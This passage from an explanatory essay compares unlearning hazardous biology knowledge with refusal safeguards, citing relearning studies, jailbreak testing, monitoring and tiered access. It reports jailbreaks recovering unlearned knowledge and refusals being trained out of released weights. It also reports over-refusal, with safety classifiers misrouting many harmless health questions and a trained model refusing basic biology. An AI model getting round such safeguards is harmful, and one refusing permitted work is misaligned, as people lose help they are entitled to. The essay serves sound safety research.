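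If the original model's advice is often wrong, removing its expert knowledge can't make much difference, so a trial of the unlearned model would find little uplift whether or not the unlearning had worked.

### Turning people's scores into a target

The two studies recruited different kinds of novices. The people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had studied subjects such as film, English and psychology, while half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields. The trial's participants are closer to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold, so a developer would have to choose which kind of novice the model should resemble before measuring anything.

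The developer could then give a few hundred of these people a basic test and an advanced one, to complete from memory. The spread of scores would matter as much as the average, because beginners vary a lot. Suppose the middle 80% of them score between 55% and 85% on the basic test and between 22% and 38% on the advanced one. A model would count as novice-level if its scores fell within both ranges. Model B would pass. Model A would fail the basic test, and model C would fail both, with too little basic knowledge and too much advanced knowledge.

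The developer could make the target stricter by using people's answers to individual questions. If nearly all beginners know that antibiotics don't work on viruses, a model that gets this wrong has lost something important, even if its average score is fine. The developer could also identify the few advanced questions that beginners often get right, and not penalise the model for answering them correctly.

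Such a profile describes the model's answers, which may not reflect all the knowledge stored in it. Finding knowledge that the model doesn't use in its answers requires other tests, such as probes of its activations.

### An uplift trial with an unlearned model

A novice-like score is only indirect evidence that a model has become less useful to an attacker. A trial could test this directly by comparing three groups of beginners: one with only the internet, one that also has the original model, and one that also has the unlearned model. No published trial seems to have made this comparison.

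Each group would attempt two kinds of task. On advanced tasks that stand in for hazardous ones, people using the unlearned model should do about as well as those with the internet alone. On basic tasks, such as learning enough introductory virology to pass a short exam, they should do about as well as those using the original model. A blank would meet only the first condition, while a model with its expertise intact would meet only the second, provided that the original model helps people on the advanced tasks.

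Unlike a WMDP score, this would also measure the help a model can give without expert knowledge, such as finding a research paper and explaining it. Researchers would need to choose the control group carefully. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Hong and colleagues came fairly close to that by blocking AI tools, including the summaries that search engines now show. An attacker today would have those tools, so a second control group that has them might be more realistic.

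The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose each participant attempts one advanced task, and success rates are 5% with the internet alone and 17% with the original model, roughly as Zhang and colleagues found. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 105 people per group by the usual statistical standards. Showing that the unlearned model adds no more than 5 percentage points would take about 235 per group, three times as many as in the laboratory trial. Giving each person several tasks would reduce the number, and computer-based tasks would cost far less than eight weeks in a laboratory.

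The first such trial could use a harmless subject, such as tax law. Researchers have already tried to remove law and economics from models. They could remove only the advanced parts of tax law, then ask beginners to complete tax returns with the model's help. The simple returns would show whether the model had kept the basics, and the complicated ones whether it had lost the expertise.

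## Can expert knowledge be rebuilt from what remains?

A model that scores like a novice could still regain expert knowledge. Unlearning may have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so that further training brings it back. The model may be able to infer what is missing from the basics it kept. A user may also supply the knowledge, for instance by pasting a research paper into the prompt. Better unlearning could in principle remove hidden knowledge. Inference and outside help are harder to prevent because the basics make both easier, and a novice-level model is meant to keep the basics.

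### Was the knowledge removed or only hidden?

Linear probes can miss a fact that is still in a model's weights, because they only measure what the model computes while it processes a question. If unlearning stops the model from retrieving the fact, the probe finds nothing. This limits the early evidence that seemed to favour removal, in which Li and colleagues and later researchers found almost no trace of the right answers with linear probes. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that jailbreaks still work on RMU models even though probes get low scores on them.

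Deeb and Roger use a stricter definition. Unlearning has removed a fact only if the final weights would have been the same had the fact been different, apart from random variation in training. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, nothing in the model's weights should show whether it originally learned 1948 or 1949.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" estimates how much knowledge is left by training altered models further, then testing them on removed facts that this training didn't cover. Knowing some of these facts, such as the years of different historical events, doesn't help in guessing the others, so any that came back had probably been in the weights all along. The tests covered RMU and two other methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B. After the further training, the altered models reached at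 least 88% of the original model's accuracy on knowledge from its original training, including a version of WMDP.

The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, correcting for guessing would lower the figure to about 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened unlearning with RMU until accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, further training still brought back much of what it was supposed to forget. A model can therefore lose the basics while its expert knowledge is still in the weights.

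*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models still tend to regain forgotten content, even after training on harmless texts that don't contain it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that RMU resisted recovery much better than other methods. Ordinary scores on the forgotten questions didn't show this difference. The paper also found severe damage to harmless knowledge close to the removed subject.

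The clearest progress has come from methods such as REX, which delete the weights that hold the hazardous knowledge, so further training restores much less of it.

### Which expert facts follow from the basics?

Deeb and Roger's test works only for facts that nobody could guess from other facts, but many advanced facts can be inferred. A model that keeps the basics and can reason may work them out again even after perfect removal, as with the lower drug dose for patients with failing kidneys. This argument applies to any novice-level model, but its strength depends on what the model keeps and which facts are missing.

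The goal includes keeping the basics, but many altered models lose them too and so have little to reason from. This accidentally makes the expert knowledge somewhat harder to infer, and a method that preserved the basics would lose that protection.

Developers also want the altered model to reason well about everything else. They can't rely on weak reasoning to stop it from rebuilding expert knowledge, because models can now solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports one such case, in which a model proved a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus.

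A model can rebuild some advanced facts from the basics, but not others. Suppose a developer removes the fact that an egg takes longer to boil in La Paz, high in the Andes, than in Lima, on the coast. The model can easily work this out from three basic facts it retains: air pressure drops with height, water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, and eggs cook more slowly in cooler water. With a table of boiling points, it can also estimate that water in La Paz boils at about 88°C. But it can't derive how many extra minutes a local cook allows for a soft yolk, because people learned that by boiling eggs.

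Inference can also narrow down an answer without settling it. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date of a million years ago, but not 1949. Narrowing the options may be enough to get the right answer on a multiple-choice test, but someone working in a laboratory would still have to try the options that remain.

Expertise is easier to infer in some hazardous subjects than in others. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger lists biology, and virology in particular, among the subjects that are very hard to rediscover from scratch, but says an AI system could probably rediscover known types of software flaw with enough thinking time.

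One reason for the difference may be how easily a model can check its guesses. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known scientific result from a model to see whether the model can rediscover it. The paper suggests starting with mathematics and algorithms, because software can check those answers automatically, while chemistry and biology need checks of their own. A model can run a program it has written and fix the mistakes, but checking a guess about a biological measurement takes an experiment. A novice-level model would therefore probably find it easier to rebuild expert knowledge in computer security than in biology.

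### Reinventing forgotten algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues tested something close to Yang's proposal in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They made three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, forget well-known algorithms such as Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route through a network. Each model then had 128 attempts at programming problems that called for the forgotten algorithm. It could run its code and get feedback. An attempt succeeded only if the program passed every test within a time limit.

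Without hints, the models together reinvented 11 of the 20 algorithms. Their success rates for Dijkstra's algorithm were 56%, 9% and 88%. They reinvented 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rates as easier, but none of the six it rates as hardest. Reasoning at length before answering made a large difference. Of two models from the same family and of the same size, the one designed to reason this way reinvented ten algorithms and the other reinvented six.

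Some of these successes may have come from memory, since the unlearning was probably incomplete. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the results as a rough upper limit on what the models could reinvent. But that limit applies only to these small models, and a larger model may easily derive facts that they can't.

Models can also infer facts during training that no training text states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". No text identified City 50337, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris, without writing out any reasoning. Such inference was unreliable for complicated patterns, especially in smaller models. Still, a filter that removes every text stating an advanced fact may leave enough clues for a model to learn it anyway.

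### Forgetting a fact but not its neighbours

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) turned the inference argument into a standard for unlearning. A model has "deeply" unlearned a fact only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model still has. They taught four models about 100 invented people and tried to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time. For example, a model might lose the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child but retain the facts that identify Camila's husband and say he is Wyatt's father. The missing relationship is then easy to deduce, assuming nobody has remarried.

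Deeply unlearning one relationship can require removing more than ten facts. On average, none of the four methods could remove at least 80% of those facts while keeping at least 80% of the others. The methods did more damage to facts about other family relationships than to facts about birthplaces and jobs, so the damage was again worst close to the target.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied real facts. Their example is a model that forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They used five methods to remove 200 facts from each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then asked the altered models about related facts and gave the ones they still believed to a stronger model, o4-mini. This judge rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the missing fact:

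effectiveness = average of (rating before unlearning − rating after) ÷ rating before

A score of 1 means the judge could no longer infer any of the facts. Taking related facts into account, rather than checking only the target fact, lowered the score by at least 20% in most cases and by over 30% in more than half. Some of these drops were tiny in absolute terms, such as from 0.027 to 0.007. SCRUB on Qwen2.5-7B is a clearer example, with one version's score falling from 0.715 to 0.516.

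The results show what a good reasoner could infer from the model's remaining knowledge, which may be more than the altered model would infer by itself. The judge also accepted fairly weak evidence. For example, it inferred that an architecture firm had created a building because the firm was known for its connection with the property company that owned it. That is a sensible guess, but property companies own buildings by many architects.

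In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to three models, then asked the altered models about the removed facts, both directly and through six kinds of question that required multi-step reasoning. How much a model seemed to have forgotten depended heavily on the kind of question. With one method, Llama-3.1-8B lost 64% of its accuracy on questions that follow a chain of facts, but only 28% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. With gradient ascent, it lost 89% on the backward questions and 33% on questions that work by elimination. A test with only one kind of question could therefore be very misleading.

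When models write out their reasoning before they answer, a forgotten fact can reappear in that reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as removing the information from both the reasoning and the answer.

### Cutting the paths back to a fact

If a model can rebuild a fact from related ones, the developer can remove some of those too. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) search for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that blocks every line of reasoning to the target. Suppose a model can infer the fact about eggs in La Paz in two ways. The invented numbers show its confidence in each fact.

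| Line of reasoning | Fact about La Paz | Fact about water | Fact about eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | It is much higher than Lima (0.90) | Water boils at a lower temperature higher up (0.80) | Eggs cook more slowly in cooler water (0.95) |
| Pressure | Its air pressure is lower than Lima's (0.70) | Water boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure (0.85) | Eggs cook more slowly in cooler water (0.95) |

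The model's confidence in a line of reasoning equals its confidence in the weakest fact, which is 0.80 for the line about height and 0.70 for the line about pressure. To block both, the developer has to remove at least one fact from each. The method assigns each removal a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that fact. Removing the weakest fact from each line would give a total penalty of 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50. Removing the fact about eggs blocks both lines with a penalty of only 0.95, so the method chooses that one.

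That is also the fact a cook needs most. A developer could try to protect a novice's knowledge by setting a very high penalty for removing basic facts, but every fact in this example is basic, so any cut would remove some of that knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. For each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, they chose 100 known facts with many supporting paths as targets. They removed the targets alone, the targets with all the supporting facts they had found, or the targets with the minimum cut. The table shows the results for one of five unlearning methods, a version of NPO that also trains on facts to keep. A path score of 1 means every supporting path is broken. The other columns show the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

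| Facts removed | Qwen, path score | Qwen, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma, path score | Gemma, nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |

The minimum cut was a good compromise on Qwen, but this was its best result there for nearby knowledge. With the other four methods, only about 75% to 78% of nearby answers stayed the same. On Gemma, the minimum cut left many paths usable. A perfect path score can also be meaningless. When gradient ascent removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, the path score was 1.000, but every nearby answer changed and the model failed every question on a reasoning test.

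The task gets harder as the number of facts grows. On Qwen, the minimum cut's average path score fell from 0.99 for 50 target facts to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest their search may have found fewer of the supporting paths for the additional targets. Expert knowledge of virology includes far more than 200 facts, and the connections between them are much less tidy than those in a fictional family tree.

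### A specialist text in the prompt

Even after perfect removal, a user can put the knowledge back. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model with the concept of a tiger removed. The model keeps the concept of a cat, and it needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to recognise a zebra. A user can then restore the concept of a tiger by mentioning "a big striped cat". The same would work on a model that was never trained on text about tigers, so no improvement in unlearning can prevent it.

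Models can also learn from longer texts, which are usually needed to explain expert knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a research abstract in the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues' altered models could use explanations of the algorithms they had forgotten. A general hint raised the three altered models' average success rates by only 5 to 9 percentage points, while a step-by-step explanation raised them by 38 to 42. With an explanation, the largest model solved problems requiring Strassen's method of multiplying matrices in 88% of attempts, up from 0%.

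A novice-level model that is given a specialist text can define the terms, restate the argument in simpler words and apply the text to the user's situation. It needs basic knowledge to do this, since a model with no knowledge of cells would struggle to explain a paper about them. But it probably can't detect errors, outdated claims or the omission of a step that specialists take for granted. Even with the text, unlearning therefore leaves the model less helpful than an expert, particularly when the text is incomplete.

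This protection will probably weaken. Roger expects models to get better both at rediscovering removed knowledge and at learning it from text a user supplies. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users send and what the model writes. They expect those filters to have limits too, partly because a request can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another.

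## Is a model that knows less better than one that declines?

A developer can also leave a model's expert knowledge in place and stop it from answering dangerous questions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their strongest models. This works only as long as the safeguards hold, but it has some advantages over removing knowledge.

### The case for withholding

A patient with a puzzling blood test wants an expert's opinion in simple words rather than a novice's opinion. Only a model that still has the expertise can give that. Students are in a similar position, because good introductory teaching depends on knowing more than the introduction covers.

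A model with expert knowledge may also be better at spotting a dangerous request, as a pharmacist is more likely than a cashier to notice something odd about a shopping list. A model that declines at least tells the user that it isn't answering, whereas a model with missing knowledge may make something up.

The usual objection to a model that declines is that its refusals spread to harmless questions. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, try to prevent this with a method called Token Inoculation. They argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it has to withhold, so they train it to produce those answers, but only after a marker controlled by the company running the model.

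In the first stage, the model trains on 5,000 documents from WMDP's biology forget set, mixed with Wikipedia text, and the marker appears before each sentence that seems hazardous. To find those sentences, Lee and colleagues use a second model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They separately average the lists for sentences with laboratory terms such as "recombinant" and for sentences with clinical terms such as "patient". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a sentence gets a marker if its list points closely enough that way, as about 40% do.

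The second stage uses 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on the same documents. The model learns to give the hazardous answer when the marker comes just before it, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when there is no marker. Another 7,089 examples of conversation, common-sense questions and school science train it to keep answering everything else. In normal use the company leaves the marker out, so a hazardous question should get a refusal. If users type the marker into their question, the model refuses slightly more often.

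Sentence scoring is crude. In one published passage, the marker comes before a sentence of textbook immunology that lists the immune cells that keep the Epstein–Barr virus under control.

### Refusals compared with wrong answers

Lee and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5-14B and compared it with ordinary refusal training and several unlearning methods. The table shows the results, in percentages, when the models had to write their own answers. The hazardous questions come from WMDP, and the virology questions are the introductory ones from MMLU.

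| Model | Hazardous: right | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: wrong | Virology: right | Virology: refused | Virology: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 34.3 | 0.0 | 65.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.8 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 40.4 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.4 | 21.7 | 48.2 | 30.1 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

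The two unlearned models almost never declined, and most of their answers were wrong. With Token Inoculation, the model refused 30% of the virology questions, but its share of right answers fell by only about 5 points. Most of those refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers, and a student might well prefer the refusals.

Wrong answers may also be dangerous. Lee and colleagues had three other models check the answers to the hazardous questions for actionable detail, such as procedures or quantities. At least one found such detail in 45.0% of the original model's answers, 13.8% of RMU's and 6.9% of Token Inoculation's. But the judging models didn't have the correct answers, so a detailed procedure that would fail counted as much as one that would work. The figure for RMU therefore probably overstates how much an attacker would gain.

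For the multiple-choice version of the tests, Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score:

safety = 1 − (hazardous score after ÷ hazardous score before)

usefulness = virology score after ÷ virology score before

combined score = 2 × safety × usefulness ÷ (safety + usefulness)

Token Inoculation lowered the hazardous score from 79.2% to 17.9% and the virology score from 53.6% to 48.2%. This gives it a safety score of 0.77, a usefulness score of 0.90 and a combined score of 0.83. RMU's combined score was 0.69 and its hazardous score fell to 22.9%, so it must have kept only about two-thirds of the original virology score.

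Token Inoculation had the highest combined score on all five models tested. On Phi-4-14B, however, it scored 0.79 and ordinary refusal training scored 0.76, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

Ordinary refusal training might also do better with different examples. In biology, neither method's training included harmless virology questions for the model to answer, only much easier science. When Lee and colleagues applied Token Inoculation to computer security, they added harmless questions from the same field because they expected too many refusals without them. The biology results show that learning the hazardous answers helps when such examples are missing, but not how much it would help if they were included.

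Token Inoculation also made the model refuse too much basic biology. In a test that resembled a normal chat, the model refused about a fifth of MMLU's general biology questions, and its score on them fell from 89.6% to 66.4%. A novice-level model should be able to answer most of those questions.

### Does refusing a question require knowing the answer?

Lee and colleagues tested their central claim by varying the share of correct answers after the marker from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones. The correlation across 24 runs was 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings.

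However, every run started from the same model, which had already been trained on the subject, so the experiment doesn't include a model that never learned it. The runs that left the model with less knowledge also trained it on more wrong answers, which could have impaired it in other ways.

Rathi and Radford trained such models, and their result counts against the claim. They trained their largest models, including those that had learned almost no medicine because of token filtering, to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests. They then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked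 badly, because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think the filtered models were separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Someone who reads no Hungarian can similarly pick out the Hungarian books in a bookshop but can't tell the poetry from the tax guides. The filtered models likewise had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

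The two papers are compatible because they concern different kinds of refusal. A model can recognise that a question is medical without knowing medicine, but it may need to know some virology to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one that uses the same words. Rathi and Radford's test didn't require this finer distinction, because its ordinary requests were not close to medicine.

For a novice-level model, unfamiliarity could even be useful. If a filter removed only advanced virology, the unfamiliar questions would mostly be advanced ones, and training could teach the model to say it doesn't know. This would deal with much of the worry about confident wrong answers, but nobody seems to have tried it with a filter that sorts material by how advanced it is.

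### The case for knowing less

A model that withholds what it knows has to do so every time, against people who can keep trying. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, and had not found one. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

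Catching them requires monitoring. Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days for this purpose. A model that really lacks the knowledge would need less monitoring, at least for that subject, and would still be safe if the monitoring failed.

The difference is greatest when a developer releases the weights. Refusals are then easy to train away, and the developer can't check requests or control who uses a special marker. Lee and colleagues accept this and designed Token Inoculation only for models that stay on a company's servers. With the marker in place, their model scored 80.4% on the hazardous questions, slightly above the original model, so anyone who had the weights would have all the hazardous knowledge.

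Some ways of making a model know less protect released weights better than others. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took about 13 times as much training text after token removal as after RMU. A developer who plans to release a model's weights therefore needs to keep the knowledge out from the start, or store it in parts of the model that are deleted before release.

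The main drawback of removing expert knowledge is that legitimate experts get less help from the model. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A model with no advanced toxicology couldn't help much with developing a similar drug, even if the person asking were trustworthy.

Like Li and colleagues, Rathi and Radford suggest giving trusted users a complete model, but their public model would be trained on filtered data rather than having knowledge removed after training. Because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, the developer could train one filtered model and then teach a copy the missing material, instead of training the complete model from scratch. They expect this extra teaching to be fairly efficient for a developer but to still take an attacker a lot of compute.

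### Tiered access in 2026

In their own programmes, the developers mostly vary a model's safeguards instead of its knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's two current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, as the same underlying model. The safeguards barely reduce performance outside the restricted areas. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

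When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers it. The public therefore gets a mixture of the two policies, because the strongest model doesn't answer but one with less knowledge does.

At first, the classifiers flagged far too much. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 during its first few days. The system sent 48.6% of them to the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, including 88.9% of those about cancer. The word "survive" triggered the switch 95% of the time. The classifier was plainly reacting to words associated with illness rather than to danger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, answered about nine in ten of the flagged questions. Fable users still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which is a capable model, so the harm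 was probably smaller than these percentages suggest.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the narrower rules that replaced these in August. Fable may now interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and teach biology at an educational level. Requests that are clearly harmful or could serve good or bad purposes still go to the weaker model, as do some that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are all restricted.

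These rules come close to offering the public novice-level help from an expert model, but they don't limit help strictly by how advanced it is. They list virology as a restricted subject, which leaves it unclear how they treat a beginner's question about viruses, while a doctor can now get fairly advanced clinical support.

Biologists need approval to use Anthropic models stronger than Opus. In August, the company said that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to Opus for now, and that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for stronger models. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, and security teams have a separate one. According to an earlier Anthropic document, when staff exempted users from the classifiers, they examined whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies, and how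 well it protected its information.

OpenAI offers biologists several routes to its models. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use its mainline models for biology after describing themselves and their plans. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) covers a specialised model, which has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions with good enough biosafety and security controls a less restricted service. In describing this program, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

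Such programmes suit a large university better than a retired virologist or a small clinic with nobody in charge of information security. They also give developers a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Limiting the public model to a novice's knowledge wouldn't solve this, because somebody would still have to choose who gets the expert model.

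### Which policy suits which release?

A model whose weights anyone can download should know less, because declining to share knowledge works only while a company controls the model. The developer has to accept that specialists will find the model disappointing and that some users will supply the missing documents themselves.

A model that declines is usually better when it runs on a company's own servers. Patients and students get an expert's explanations, vetted researchers can use the full model, and the company can correct a bad rule within weeks, as Anthropic did. This policy suits computer security especially well because attack and defence overlap so much and removed knowledge is relatively easy to rebuild.

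The argument for removal is stronger when a single failure could be catastrophic and hardly anyone has a legitimate need for the material. Removing the topics in BioTIER's top tier from every model, including the ones for vetted users, would therefore affect few legitimate users. The developer could withhold, rather than remove, the much larger body of knowledge that working scientists need.

A hosted service could also use a novice-level model as its fallback when a classifier flags a question. A student whose question is flagged by mistake would still get a good basic answer, while an attacker would reach a model without the expertise. Anthropic's fallback models are weaker than Fable at everything, so a student who is flagged for a difficult but harmless question gets a worse answer than necessary. A filtered copy of the strongest model might reason nearly as well as the original, although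 that would also make it better at working out what the filter had removed.
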